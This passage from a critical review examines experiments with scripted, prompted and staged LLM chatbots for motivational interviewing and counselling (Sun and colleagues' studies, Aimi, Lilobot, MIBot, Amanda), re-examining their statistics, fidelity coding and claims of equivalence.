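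Sun and colleagues overstate their results when they write in their abstract that the LLMs with scripts significantly outperformed the other chatbots in empathy, relevance and adherence to therapeutic principles. Neither LLM with a script was significantly more relevant than the scripted chatbot, and the fine-tuned LLM beat the scripted chatbot only on empathy. The prompted LLM did significantly better than the unguided one on relevance and MI style, but was hardly any better on empathy.

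### Structure and feeling understood

An independent experiment also found that structure improves a conversation without making the agent seem more empathetic. In *Structure Matters* (2026), Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three GPT-4o chatbots for eight days. The chatbots were meant to support a self-help method in which people imagine caring for their childhood selves. In the staged version, a program moved the conversation through 12 steps, with a specialised prompt for each step and a memory of earlier conversations. The second version combined the same prompts into one long instruction, and the third had no information about the method.

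Users rated the staged version as clearly more natural (3.96 out of 5) than the unguided chatbot (3.21) or the version with one long instruction (3.04). The unguided chatbot had the highest average for empathy (3.90, against 3.73 for the staged version and 3.44 for the long instruction), but these differences were not significant. Each rating came from a single question, so only large differences would have been easy to detect.

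The greater naturalness may be due to shorter messages. The staged chatbot's messages averaged 230 characters, while the unguided one's averaged 635. Users received about twice as many messages from the staged chatbot (21 per person compared with 10), but multiplying these counts by the average lengths shows that they received less text in total. The higher message count therefore does not necessarily mean stronger behavioural engagement. Elahimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that the staged version was also the only one with a memory, so the stages may not fully explain the results.

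It may be hard to change how empathetic GPT-4o seems. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three GPT-4o exercise coaches. They told one to avoid empathy, left another with the model's default behavior, and gave the third a module that chose empathetic responses the way clinicians do. The 13 people in the analysis used all three over six weeks and had trouble telling them apart. They rated the coaches' empathy at 4.62, 4.79 and 4.96, each with a margin of error of more than 0.7. If an explicit instruction to avoid empathy has so little visible effect, a script about step goals is unlikely to have much either.

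### Counting scripted questions

Sun and colleagues also measured how closely each chatbot followed the experts' plan by calculating the share of scripted questions it asked and the share of topics it brought to a natural end.

| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Topics completed |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 98.81% | 100% |
| Unguided LLM | 12.62% | 85.71% |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 70.24% | 71.43% |
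| Prompted LLM | 96.42% | 97.62% |

The count of questions is a poor measure of the unguided LLM's skill because the LLM had never seen the questions. Its 12.62% shows how often it happened to ask something that the experts had also written. A better question about confidence than the one in the script would have scored nothing. Sun and colleagues label the scripted chatbot the "oracle", meaning the standard for judging the rest. It could hardly have scored less than 100%, since a chatbot that read out every question and ignored every answer would get the same score.

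The measure is more useful for the two LLMs with access to the script. The prompted LLM followed nearly all of the script while changing the wording, and the fine-tuned LLM missed almost a third of the questions. This matters to developers who must guarantee that a chatbot asks about, say, chest pain before recommending exercise.

The prompted LLM also had a higher completion rate. Its prompt included an instruction to say goodbye at the end of a topic and send the user to the questionnaire, while the unguided LLM's prompt had no instruction about ending. The percentages are consistent with 42 conversations per chatbot, in which case the prompted LLM completed 41 and the unguided LLM 36. The instruction about ending could by itself account for this gap of five conversations.

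Nobody coded the conversations for MI fidelity in either study, so the scores for MI style are users' impressions.

### Checking the statistics of Study 1

The reported standard deviation for motivation is 0.00 for all four chatbots, which would mean that everyone gave the same chatbot the same rating. This is inconsistent with the scripted chatbot's average of 2.86, because participants could only choose whole numbers.

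The printed standard deviations probably describe the spread between the questions in each measure, not between people. Motivation had only one question, so there was no spread to report. Empathy had two, and its standard deviations range from 0.10 to 0.18. Using them to calculate d for the prompted LLM's advantage in empathy gives about 4, which is implausibly large.

The regression results give a better estimate. Sun and colleagues report the same difference in points (0.53) and in standard deviations (0.52), so the real standard deviation must be 0.53 ÷ 0.52, or about 1. The advantage in empathy is therefore about half a standard deviation. Sun and colleagues call this large, but by the usual convention it is medium. It is slightly smaller than the empathy gap between MI Roby and confrontational Roby (0.64).

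The empathy measure is also limited, because Sun and colleagues used only two of He and colleagues' three questions. One extra point on either question would raise the average by half a point, which is roughly the whole effect. A chatbot that misreads a typed message will lose points on "seems to understand me" for reasons unrelated to warmth.

Comparing three LLM chatbots with the scripted one on eight ratings takes 24 tests. If the chatbots were identical, about one test should still come out significant by chance, whereas seven did. The ratings are related, so a false positive on one makes false positives on others more likely, but seven significant results are still hard to explain by chance alone.

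The individual results are less secure. Sun and colleagues describe a correction for multiple tests only where they compare prompting with fine-tuning. Correcting for all 24 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.002, and none of the comparisons with the scripted chatbot would meet it. A less strict correction, for the three tests on each rating, gives a threshold of 0.017. The prompted LLM's advantages in empathy, MI style and motivation (all p = 0.01) would then remain significant, but its advantage in engagement (p = 0.03) and the empathy advantages of the unguided and fine-tuned LLMs (both p = 0.04) would not. It would still be odd to dismiss those empathy results, because three chatbots built on the same model all scored about half a point above the scripted one.

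The study was also too small to find modest effects. Sun and colleagues calculated that 30 people would be enough to detect a "medium" effect of d = 0.25 with 90% power. They must have meant f = 0.25, which is equivalent to d = 0.5. Detecting a d of 0.25 between two chatbots would take about 170 participants, each using both. The lack of a significant difference in alliance is therefore weak evidence that alliance did not differ.

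### Choosing a strategy before writing

To reduce the work of writing full scripts, Sun and colleagues developed a method that uses two LLM calls. In the first, the LLM uses the conversation so far to choose whether the next turn should be a question, a reflection, some advice or a combination. In the second, it writes the reply. They call this "script-strategy aligned generation", and use "script-aligned generation" for the method of the prompted and fine-tuned LLMs. Like Aimi, the strategy-based LLM plans before it writes, but it uses far fewer steps.

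The LLM rephrases something the experts wrote if the chosen strategy is a question or advice, and writes freely if it is a reflection. The experts therefore supply only the topics, 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice, and don't have to design the branches. The questions and advice make up 37.5% of the 1,876 utterances. This share doesn't measure how much work the experts save, because a good question may take longer to write than a short acknowledgement. Sun and colleagues did not measure the experts' time and say that their evidence of efficiency is indirect. The published prompt has no place for the experts' questions or advice, so another team would have to guess how the chatbot retrieved them.

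Sun and colleagues allow free reflections because they consider them less risky than questions and advice. This is sensible for physical harm, since a poor reflection is unlikely to lead someone with a heart condition to go running. But it can still strengthen sustain talk, and the method controls only when the chatbot reflects, not what it reflects.

*Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment by much the same team, gave LLMs excerpts from real counselling sessions and had them write the counsellor's next turn, with or without choosing an MI strategy first. Six MI experts rated the replies with a strategy as closer to MI principles. But 55 lay people found GPT-4's replies more empathetic when it hadn't chosen a strategy, by 3.94 to 3.68 on excerpts from one dataset and 3.99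 to 3.87 on the other. With Vicuna, a smaller open model, they preferred the replies that followed a strategy.

One example helps explain the disagreement. A smoker said that five cigarettes a day was going well. Without a strategy, GPT-4 warmly replied that this was good to hear and told the smoker to "keep doing what works best for you" to cut down or stay at that level. With a strategy, it praised the smoker's thoughtfulness and asked whether there was anything they would like to change. Lay raters gave the first reply 5 for empathy and the second 4, even though the first comes close to encouraging the smoker to continue and the second invites change talk.

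Sun and colleagues suggest that lay people may find strict MI rigid. Length could be another reason, since GPT-4's replies with a strategy were less than half as long as those without one on one dataset and about 60% as long on the other. The raters were reading other people's conversations, and they gave the real therapists' replies the lowest empathy scores (2.92 and 2.87), perhaps because transcribed speech reads badly. Their ratings are therefore a doubtful guide to how clients feel.

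The same experiment tested whether LLMs can choose strategies well. On the simpler dataset, GPT-4 picked the same strategy as the human therapist in 50% of cases, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o did so in 63.6%. These figures understate the models' ability because there is often more than one reasonable next move. In the smoking example, the experts rated GPT-4's choice higher than the therapist's.

### Ten days with two chatbots

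Study 2 tested the strategy-based LLM over several days instead of in a single sitting. The 21 participants used a phone app with a chatbot and a step counter. Everyone spent five days with the scripted chatbot and five with an LLM, in varying order. One group used the prompted LLM from Study 1, and the other used the strategy-based LLM. Participants rated the chatbot every day.

| Rating | Scripted | Prompted LLM | p | Scripted | Strategy-based LLM | p |
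|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 3.28 | 3.87 | 0.02 | 3.56 | 3.83 | 0.10 |
| Empathy | 2.81 | 3.54 | < 0.01 | 2.67 | 3.70 | 0.01 |
| Engagement | 2.69 | 3.18 | 0.07 | 2.74 | 3.23 | 0.10 |
| MI style | 3.38 | 3.83 | 0.04 | 3.59 | 3.90 | 0.09 |

The empathy gains were larger than in Study 1, at 0.73 with the prompted LLM and 1.03 with the strategy-based one. This suggests that the advantage lasts after people have used an LLM for a few days, and it may grow as a script's limits become more obvious. Engagement rose by 0.49 in both groups, but neither increase was significant.

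Only the prompted LLM scored significantly higher than the scripted chatbot on alliance, but the two LLMs' scores were almost equal, at 3.87 and 3.83. The gains differed because the group with the strategy-based LLM rated the scripted chatbot 3.56, while the other group rated it 3.28. With ten or eleven people in each group, a few generous raters could account for that difference. The scores therefore do not support the conclusion that the full script builds a relationship and the partial one does not.

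The two gains are also closer together in the statistical model, at 0.49 and 0.37, than in the averages. The p-values imply a standard error of a little over 0.2 for each gain, so the difference of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.3 and is far from significant.

Even the significant result for alliance needs some caution. It was one of 14 comparisons with the scripted chatbot, with no stated correction for multiple testing. The analysis used generalised estimating equations, which allow for repeated ratings by the same person but tend to produce p-values that are too low with fewer than about 40 people, unless the analyst adjusts for this. The result is best seen as a promising sign that agrees in direction with Study 1, where the prompted LLM also had the highest alliance score.

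### Why "no difference" does not mean equivalent

Sun and colleagues found no significant differences between the prompted and the strategy-based LLM, with p-values from 0.58 to 0.97. They conclude that the partial script achieved comparable therapeutic effectiveness with less than 40% of the content. This is the paper's most practical claim, but the study had 21 participants, which is too few to establish it.

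*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can arise because two things are practically the same or because the study is too small to tell them apart. Researchers can use an equivalence test to distinguish these cases. In the standard procedure, explained in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), they first choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then use two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. They can do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval and seeing whether all of it lies within the chosen limits.

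Suppose that a developer would accept a loss of up to 0.25 points of alliance in return for a shorter script. That is about half of what the prompted LLM gained over the scripted chatbot. The strategy-based LLM scored 0.04 lower than the prompted one, and the standard deviations were 0.63 and 0.52. With groups of ten and eleven:

standard error ≈ √(0.52² ÷ 10 + 0.63² ÷ 11) ≈ 0.25

90% interval ≈ −0.04 ± 1.73 × 0.25, or −0.47 to 0.39

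The interval extends well beyond 0.25 points in both directions, so the strategy-based LLM could be as good as the prompted one, noticeably better, or so much worse that it loses nearly all of the gain over the scripted chatbot. If there is no true difference between the two LLMs, a study with separate groups would need about 90 people in each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.25 points. It would need fewer if everyone tried both LLMs, which nobody did in Study 2.

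The near-identical averages are still mildly encouraging, because even a study this small would probably have shown a difference if leaving out most of the script had ruined the conversation.

### Motivation and step counts

Average motivation to exercise rose by a similar amount with every chatbot, from 3.74 to 4.07 with the scripted chatbot, 4.13 with the prompted LLM and 4.14 with the strategy-based LLM. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write that the scripted chatbot had a limited effect. Their statistical model gives it a much smaller gain than the averages do (0.11 instead of 0.33), and they do not explain why. They also report a standard deviation of 3.70 for one of the starting scores, which is impossible on a five-point scale and is presumably a misprint for 0.70, the figure in the other two rows.

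The identical starting scores raise another problem, because participants used one chatbot after the other and should have started the second with the motivation they had after the first. If Sun and colleagues measured both gains from the score before the study, the second chatbot's gain includes changes from the first five days. Varying the order spreads this error across the chatbots but also makes any difference between them harder to detect.

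The paper graphs daily steps but reports no statistical test of them. Steps were similar on the first day. They then rose with the prompted LLM until the fourth day, rose with the strategy-based LLM to the highest final average, and fell with the scripted chatbot before recovering slightly. This pattern is consistent with LLMs being better coaches, but with about ten people using each LLM for five days, a rainy weekend or one person's hiking trip could also produce it.

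Li and colleagues show how noisy such data are. The average change in participants' steps over a week differed by fewer than 200 steps between the most and least empathetic coach, with margins of error of roughly 800 to 1,350. Steps also rose by about 69 for every day people spent in the study, whichever coach they had, so a rise with one chatbot is weak evidence of that chatbot's effect without a careful comparison.

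### An LLM that plays the client

Rules can also control an LLM more tightly than a script in a prompt does. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) used rules to control an LLM in Lilobot, a training program for volunteers at a Dutch child helpline. The user is the trainee counsellor, and the chatbot plays a bullied child who has contacted the helpline. The results therefore concern how convincing the simulated child is, not whether a client feels understood or forms an alliance.

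Lilobot tracks what the child believes, wants and intends to do. If the trainee asks how the bullying feels, the program raises the child's trust and selects a suitable response. If the trainee skips a phase of the counselling method, the child may leave. In the original version, software matched the trainee's message to a meaning on a list and picked one of four prewritten replies. In the hybrid version, an LLM (Llama 3.2) does the matching and writes a new reply modelled on those four. If the message matches nothing on the list, the LLM answers in character without examples.

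The program, not the LLM, determines how the child's state of mind changes. This gives firmer control than instructing GPT-4o to follow a tree, although the program does not control the LLM's answers to unexpected messages.

In an experiment, 37 adults recruited online spent 15 minutes with each version. They rated the hybrid child more human-like (0.79 compared with 0.35, on a scale from −3 to 3) and felt more positive towards it (0.86 compared with 0.13), and 26 of the 37 preferred it. Engagement was only slightly higher (2.01 compared with 1.84), and the 95% interval for the difference (−0.15 to 0.47) includes zero. Al Owayyed and colleagues suspect that engagement had little room to improve because helping a distressed child is already absorbing.

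They also slowed the rule-based version down to match the LLM's delay of 15 to 25 seconds, so that speed could not explain people's preferences. Participants complained that both versions were slow.

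## An LLM coach, a novice human coach and a scripted coach

Sun and colleagues had only users' impressions of how well their chatbots practised MI. In *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Aimi's developers also had an MI expert code the transcripts and added a human coach to the comparison. The expert scored Aimi about the same as the human coach, a novice, and higher on a few measures. The scripted coach mostly scored lowest. The 18 users' ratings of the three coaches did not differ significantly, but the study was too small to show that users found them equally good.

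### One message through Aimi's workflow

Aimi sends all its prompts to Llama 3.3-70B, a medium-sized open model from Meta.

Every session starts at the engaging stage. The prompt that checks for progress lists the goals of the current stage, summarised from Miller and Rollnick's handbook. For example, if the client has already chosen walking as the behaviour to change, the goal of focusing is met and Aimi moves on to evoking.

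The words "after work" should not trigger the off-topic check, because the client is explaining what gets in the way of walking. A long complaint about a manager probably would, and Aimi would then acknowledge the complaint and steer the conversation back to exercise. Another check detects clients who have reached the planning stage but now doubt their goal and want a different one, and Aimi takes them back to the evoking stage. The developers describe no other backward step, so a client whom Aimi moves out of the engaging stage too soon has no obvious way to return to it.

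The planning prompt contains the list of strategies, the conversation so far and a document describing the programme's target behaviour, users and guidelines. Here the plan might be to reflect both sides of the client's ambivalence and ask what walking would do for them. The last prompt turns the plan into a message, such as "You'd like to be moving more, and by the evening you have nothing left. What would a bit more walking give you?"

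A reply can therefore take five calls to the model, so the developers wanted a fairly fast model. The median reply took 4.8 seconds, and 90% arrived within 6.5 seconds.

The developers argue that giving an LLM small tasks works better than giving it one long instruction, because LLMs tend to drift as conversations get longer. Their study can't confirm this, since nobody used the same model with a single prompt. Elahimanesh and colleagues' experiment gives the idea some support, because users found their staged chatbot more natural than one that combined the same prompts.

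### Three sessions in ninety minutes

In February and March 2025 the developers recruited 18 healthy adults in Singapore through their research centre's chat forum and mailing lists. All were 40 or younger, and half used chatbots daily or almost daily. Each person visited the laboratory for 90 minutes, had a typed conversation of about 20 minutes with each coach, and filled in a questionnaire after each conversation.

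The human coach was a member of the research group who had taken a ten-hour online course in MI and a two-day refresher. The developers chose a novice because experts are too scarce for a large programme. That choice is sensible, but it makes "comparable to a human coach" a fairly low standard. The scripted coach used a dialogue from earlier studies of a lifestyle programme and accepted only preset answers.

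Participants pretended to be physically inactive, although 12 of the 18 had done at least 150 minutes of activity in the past week. Someone who already exercises has little ambivalence to explore, can easily think of reasons to exercise and may find questions about those reasons tedious.

The order of the sessions depended partly on when the human coach was available, so the developers could not balance the design exactly by assigning three people to each of the six possible orders. By the third session, participants had already told their invented story twice and may have been bored, or better at telling it. Either could have helped or harmed whichever coach tended to come last.

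In *An LLM-based Motivational Interviewing Conversational Agent for Health Behaviour Change*, the version they first submitted to the journal, Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026) described the order as randomised and concluded that Aimi elicited change talk more reliably than "trained humans". The published paper, which is the better guide, calls the order quasi-randomised, the coach a novice and the comparison exploratory.

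### The expert's scores

The expert coded each session with the MISC. The figures below are medians per session, and the p-values include a correction for multiple comparisons.

| Measure | Aimi | Human | Scripted | p (Aimi and human) | p (Aimi and scripted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.003 |
| Complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.03 |
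| Open questions | 90% | 61% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| MI-consistent statements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Empathy (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Client's self-exploration (1 to 7) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Aimi did significantly better than the human only on open questions and change talk. Its lead in reflections could easily be due to chance.

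CASAA (2015), the University of New Mexico research centre that publishes the MISC, uses expert opinion to suggest thresholds for counsellors in a related coding scheme. A "fair" counsellor makes at least one reflection per question, and at least 40% of their reflections are complex. A "good" counsellor makes at least two per question, and at least 50% are complex. Aimi and the human coach both reached the 50% threshold for complex reflections, but all three coaches made fewer than one reflection per question. Human counsellors often do too. Those in *Motivational interviewing for weight management among college students during COVID-19* averaged 0.93 reflections per question, and 47.5% of their reflections were complex, so Aimi looks much like an ordinary practitioner on these two measures.

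The developers also cite Aimi's 100% for MI-consistent statements as a sign that LLMs can match human performance. But the scripted coach scored 100% too, so the measure cannot distinguish a good coach from a limited one. CASAA dropped a similar percentage from its own scheme because it was "misleading and uninformative".

The result for change talk is the most striking, since MI is supposed to work by eliciting it. However, *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2003) explains that the average level of change talk had mostly failed to predict whether clients changed. A better predictor was whether clients' language of commitment grew stronger over the session, especially towards the end. A client could produce 91% change talk by listing reasons to exercise and still leave without committing to anything. One participant said that "the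 agreement at the end" of the session with the human coach seemed achievable, which is closer to commitment language, but this is only one comment.

CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code v. 2.1*, a later edition of the manual, lets raters count a one-word answer to a counsellor's question as change talk if they judge it genuine. The role-play also makes this difficult, because it is hard to know what "genuine" means when the client is acting.

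Only one rater scored the sessions, so we can't tell how closely another expert would have agreed. CASAA reports that raters typically need 40 hours of training to code consistently. This rater also departed from the manual at least once. The scripted coach's median for MI spirit was 4.25, which is possible with 18 sessions only if some scores were half-points, and Miller and colleagues tell raters to use whole numbers. The rater could probably also recognise the scripted sessions easily, because the same lines would have recurred.

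### The users' ratings

Users rated alliance from 1 to 6 and everything else from 1 to 5. Engagement here means how engaging they found the conversation.

| Rating (median) | Aimi | Human | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 4.25 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Engagement | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Motivation to change | 3.88 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Quality of language | 3.58 | 4.00 | 3.12 |
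| Relevance | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Usability | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

No rating differed significantly across the three coaches, but the scripted coach had the lowest median on five of the seven, including all three outcomes this report compares. On empathy, users and the expert both rated Aimi and the human coach equally and the scripted coach lower. The users and the expert therefore disagreed less than "high fidelity, no difference in ratings" suggests.

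The printed p-values probably make the ratings look more alike than they were. For five of the seven ratings, the overall test has a p-value of 0.99. If the coaches were identical, a value that high would occur in about one test in a hundred, and it is hard to reconcile with median motivation ratings of 3.88, 3.50 and 3.00. The most likely explanation is that the developers also corrected the overall tests for multiple comparisons, which pushes many p-values up to the maximum. They describe a correction only for the comparisons between pairs of coaches. If they used the same method across all seven ratings, the p-value of 0.11 for alliance was about 0.02 before the correction.

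Users reported a stronger alliance with the human coach than with the scripted one (p = 0.04), which was the only significant pairwise difference. But researchers normally give little weight to a pairwise result when the overall test is not significant. Aimi had the highest median, yet the p-value for its comparison with the script was 0.99. This is possible because the test uses each person's difference between two coaches, which medians do not show.

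### Why 18 people cannot show that the coaches are equal

The developers write that participants rated Aimi as "broadly equivalent" to the human coach, but a non-significant difference does not establish equivalence. In the fidelity scores, for example, the human's median for complex reflections was 50% and the script's was 0%, yet even that difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

For alliance, the spread of the ratings allows a rough estimate of what the data can rule out. The middle half of the ratings covered 0.74 points for Aimi and 1.21 for the human. In a normal distribution this range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so the standard deviations were roughly 0.55 and 0.90. If each person's ratings of the two coaches correlate at 0.5:

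SD of the difference ≈ √(0.55² + 0.90² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.90) ≈ 0.79

standard error ≈ 0.79 ÷ √18 ≈ 0.19

90% interval ≈ 0.08 ± 1.74 × 0.19, or −0.25 to 0.41

The interval is only approximate because the ratings were not normally distributed and the calculation treats medians as averages. But it includes a difference of 0.34, the gap between the human's median and the script's, so the study cannot rule out that Aimi and the human differ by as much as the human and the script appear to. Showing that two coaches are equivalent to within 0.3 points would take about 60 people, each using both.

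The same problem affects the comparison between Aimi and the script. With 18 people, a study like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and less after a correction for multiple comparisons. Sun and colleagues found that an LLM following a script scored about half a standard deviation higher on empathy. The Aimi study had at most a 50% chance of detecting a difference that size, so the two results do not conflict.

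### Repeated paraphrase and too little advice

Participants' comments suggest that the way Aimi practised MI lowered some of its ratings. They liked that it picked up details such as a mention of hiking, and one called it the "most intuitive and informative" of the three. But the most common complaint was about its paraphrasing. One participant said "The coach repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me" and found this annoying after a while. Another understood that the repetition was meant to make her feel heard but thought the replies were too long.

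People complained that the coach used too many reflections, although it was scored as making fewer than one per question. Miller and colleagues' coding rules help to explain this, because the rater records each type of statement only once per turn. A message that paraphrased the client three times before asking a question could therefore count as one reflection and one question, but the client would still have to read all three paraphrases.

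The MISC's scoring rules also reward some of what users disliked. Simple repetition counts as a reflection, and a summary counts as a complex one if the rater is unsure whether it adds anything, so a coach that summarises too often may score better. The developers describe a "fidelity-engagement" paradox, in which technically good MI makes a conversation less engaging. The evidence here fits a simpler explanation, that the MISC counts reflections whether or not the client needed them. A skilled counsellor would presumably notice a client's impatience and stop offering reflections.

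The second complaint was that Aimi gave too little advice. One participant asked it for a suggestion and got another question. A different participant objected that Aimi asked how walking might help with health problems when he thought it should have told him.

Some of this comes with MI, and the developers sensibly propose explaining the method to users beforehand. But Aimi could have answered direct requests for advice without departing from MI, since a client who asks for advice has given permission for it, according to Miller and colleagues. The more likely cause is the workflow, which delays advice until the conversation reaches the planning stage. The developers count this among its strengths. Letting a direct request override the stage would be a small change, and it might remove one of the main complaints without lowering fidelity.

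The choice of participants may have made both complaints more common. The developers note that people who are already preparing to change or acting on a decision may want goals and plans more than reflection, and most of these participants were already active, whatever role they were playing. People who really were unsure about exercise might have found Aimi's questions more useful, but they might also have been more easily put off by a coach that repeated everything they said.

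Some participants felt that the human and scripted coaches, like Aimi, gave too little practical guidance. One said the human coach offered "merely words of encouragement", and others said the scripted coach gave facts and tips but no plan. Advice therefore does little to explain why the three coaches' ratings were so close.

### A human who took 38 seconds to reply

The human coach's median reply took 38 seconds, and a quarter of the replies took longer than 76 seconds. Aimi needed about five seconds, and the scripted coach answered instantly. One participant liked the human coach's attempts to understand why she wanted to change but "lost interest" because the replies were so slow. Another did not enjoy the session at all because of the delay.

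Slow replies also leave less time for coaching. Suppose a client takes 30 seconds to read each message and type an answer. The human coach took 55 seconds to reply on average, so a 20-minute session would have room for about 14 exchanges. With Aimi's five-second replies, there would be room for about 34. A participant might rate the human lower for motivation because they disliked waiting, or because the conversation ended before they reached a plan.

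The human coach's slower replies make the comparison with Aimi hard to interpret. If the delay lowered the human's alliance score by half a point, the human would have clearly outscored Aimi at equal speed. But the delay may also have helped the human, since it gave the coach time to think about each message and may have suggested that a person was paying attention. One participant said the session with the human had a "personal touch". The developers tried to conceal which coach was which, but the wait probably revealed which one was human.

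The developers treat speed as a real advantage of chatbots, and it is one in a typed coaching service, where a human coach would probably be slow too. But most human MI is spoken, and nobody waits 38 seconds for a reply in conversation, so the result is weak evidence of how Aimi compares with a human coach in person or on the phone.

Researchers could slow every coach to the same speed, as Al Owayyed and colleagues did with their simulated child, but this might spoil every conversation equally. Randomly assigning Aimi's users to receive replies after 5 or 40 seconds would be more informative. The difference between the two groups would show roughly how much delay lowers a coach's ratings, and researchers could then judge how much of the human coach's score delay explains.

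### What the preset answers changed

Some participants found it convenient to click on the scripted coach's preset answers. Others felt restricted, and one said the options made it seem as if the coach "was assuming how I felt", which made her trust it less. The scripted coach's ratings therefore partly reflect how participants had to respond, as well as what the coach said.

The buttons also affected the expert's scores. Miller and colleagues require spontaneity or feeling for a self-exploration score above 3, and a client who can only choose from a list cannot volunteer anything. The scripted coach's median was 3, and a better script would hardly have raised it while clients still had to answer with buttons.

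The figure for change talk has a similar problem, because the scripted coach's clients could only choose from prewritten answers. If every question offered two answers in favour of exercise and one against, a client who clicked at random would produce 67% change talk, which is also the script's actual median. The human coach's clients could type anything, so the similarity between the human coach's 73% and the script's 67% does not mean that the two were about equally good at eliciting change talk.

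Reflections are less affected because the coach makes them, but the scripted sessions contained very few. A ratio of 0.25 means one reflection for every four questions, so in a session with eight questions, the expert would have had two reflections to classify. Reclassifying one as complex would raise the share of complex reflections from 0% to 50%.

Two more versions would separate the effect of the coach's wording from the effect of how users reply. One is a scripted coach that accepts typed answers, like the one Sun and colleagues used. The other is an Aimi that writes its own messages but offers a few suggested answers to click on. If users liked the second version as much as ordinary Aimi, the freedom to type would matter less than the quality of the replies. The second version might even do better, because the participants who praised the buttons had good reason to.

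## LLM counselling agents tested without a scripted comparison

The Aimi study had only 18 participants, and they were acting. Larger studies have tested LLM agents on people with real problems, but without a scripted agent for comparison. Mahmood and colleagues tested MIBot, a chatbot for smokers, without a comparison group. Three randomised trials used non-conversational controls. Therabot, a therapy chatbot, was compared with a waiting list; Amanda, a chatbot for relationship problems, with a writing exercise; and Limbic Care, a CBT app, with PDF workbooks.

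The choice of comparison matters more for alliance and empathy than for symptoms. People on a waiting list can report how depressed they are, but they have no counsellor to rate. The alliance and empathy scores in these trials therefore come from one group only, so random assignment doesn't help interpret them.

| Agent | Participants | Comparison | Relational measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
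| MIBot | 106 smokers | None | CARE (empathy) | 42 out of 50 |
| Amanda | 258 people with a relationship problem | Writing exercise | Six-item alliance questionnaire | 4.75 out of 6 |
| Therabot | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | WAI-SR (alliance) | 3.59 out of 5 |
| Limbic Care | 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression | PDF workbooks | None | – |

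### An MI counsellor built from one prompt

Mahmood and colleagues first gave GPT-4o a prompt of a few sentences telling it to use its own knowledge of motivational interviewing (MI). They tested it on simulated smokers, played by team members or another copy of GPT-4o, and MI clinicians read the transcripts. The chatbot wrote too much, made assumptions about how much people smoked and raised the subject of smoking before building rapport. The team expanded the prompt to correct these problems, adding instructions to keep replies short, use complex reflections and avoid openings such as "It sounds like". Another copy of the model checks every reply, and any reply that seems to encourage smoking or self-harm is regenerated.

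The clinicians' complaints resemble the usual worries about unguided LLMs. No real smokers used the short prompt, so the study cannot show whether smokers would have noticed the improvements.

The main outcome was smokers' confidence that they could quit, on a scale from 0 to 10. It averaged 2.8 before the conversation, 4.6 just afterwards and 4.5 a week later. The gain of 1.7 at one week has a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.2, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The importance people attached to quitting rose by 0.5, while their readiness to start quitting hardly changed.

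It is less clear how much of the gain is due to MIBot. The team selected these 106 people from a group of 159, mostly because their confidence was low, and people chosen for a low score tend to score higher next time even without treatment. If the 53 people left out had an average confidence of 8, the whole group would have averaged about 4.5. If two confidence ratings from the same person also correlate at 0.7, the selected smokers would have risen by 0.3 × (4.5 − 2.8), or about half a point, without any counselling. The 8 and the 0.7 are guesses, but they suggest that regression to the mean could explain a substantial part of the gain, though probably not all of it. The smokers were also paid, and Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

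MIBot's 2022 version, a hybrid with scripted questions and generated reflections, comes closest to a scripted comparison. It raised confidence by 1.3 points, and the difference of 0.4 from the new version could easily be chance if the two studies had similar numbers of people and a similar spread of scores. The difference in perceived empathy is larger. The new version scored 42 on the CARE questionnaire, compared with 36 for the old one, and scored higher on all ten questions. However, the two groups of smokers took part two years apart and were not randomly assigned. The language model also changed from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4o, so the older version's reflections were worse as well as fewer. Some of the six-point difference probably comes from replacing a weak model rather than from dropping the script.

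The automated coding compared MIBot with 259 transcripts of counselling demonstrations from public websites, which other researchers had sorted into good and bad examples.

| Measure | MIBot | Good demonstrations | Bad demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent statements | 98% | 92% | 48% |
| Reflections per question | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Change talk | 59% | 53% | 23% |

These scores show that MIBot rarely argued or gave unrequested advice. They do not show that it counsels better than a person, partly because the demonstrations covered many topics besides smoking. A polite agent can also easily score well on the first measure, and the scripted coach in the Aimi study scored 100%. GPT-4o both wrote MIBot's lines and coded them, although its codes agreed reasonably well with human experts' codes.

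When the team asked smokers for three words to describe MIBot, "understanding" came up most often, 24 times. The most common criticism, "repetitive", came up six times and was also the main complaint about Aimi.

### Amanda against a writing exercise

In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) recruited people in a relationship who had a specific problem to discuss. They excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts, violence or frequent emotional abuse. Amanda was GPT-4o with a one-paragraph prompt to reflect what the person said, ask one question at a time and hold back advice until after at least ten exchanges.

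The other group wrote about a recent disagreement with their partner. They then described it from the perspective of a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone, and planned how to take that perspective in future. Both tasks took up to half an hour.

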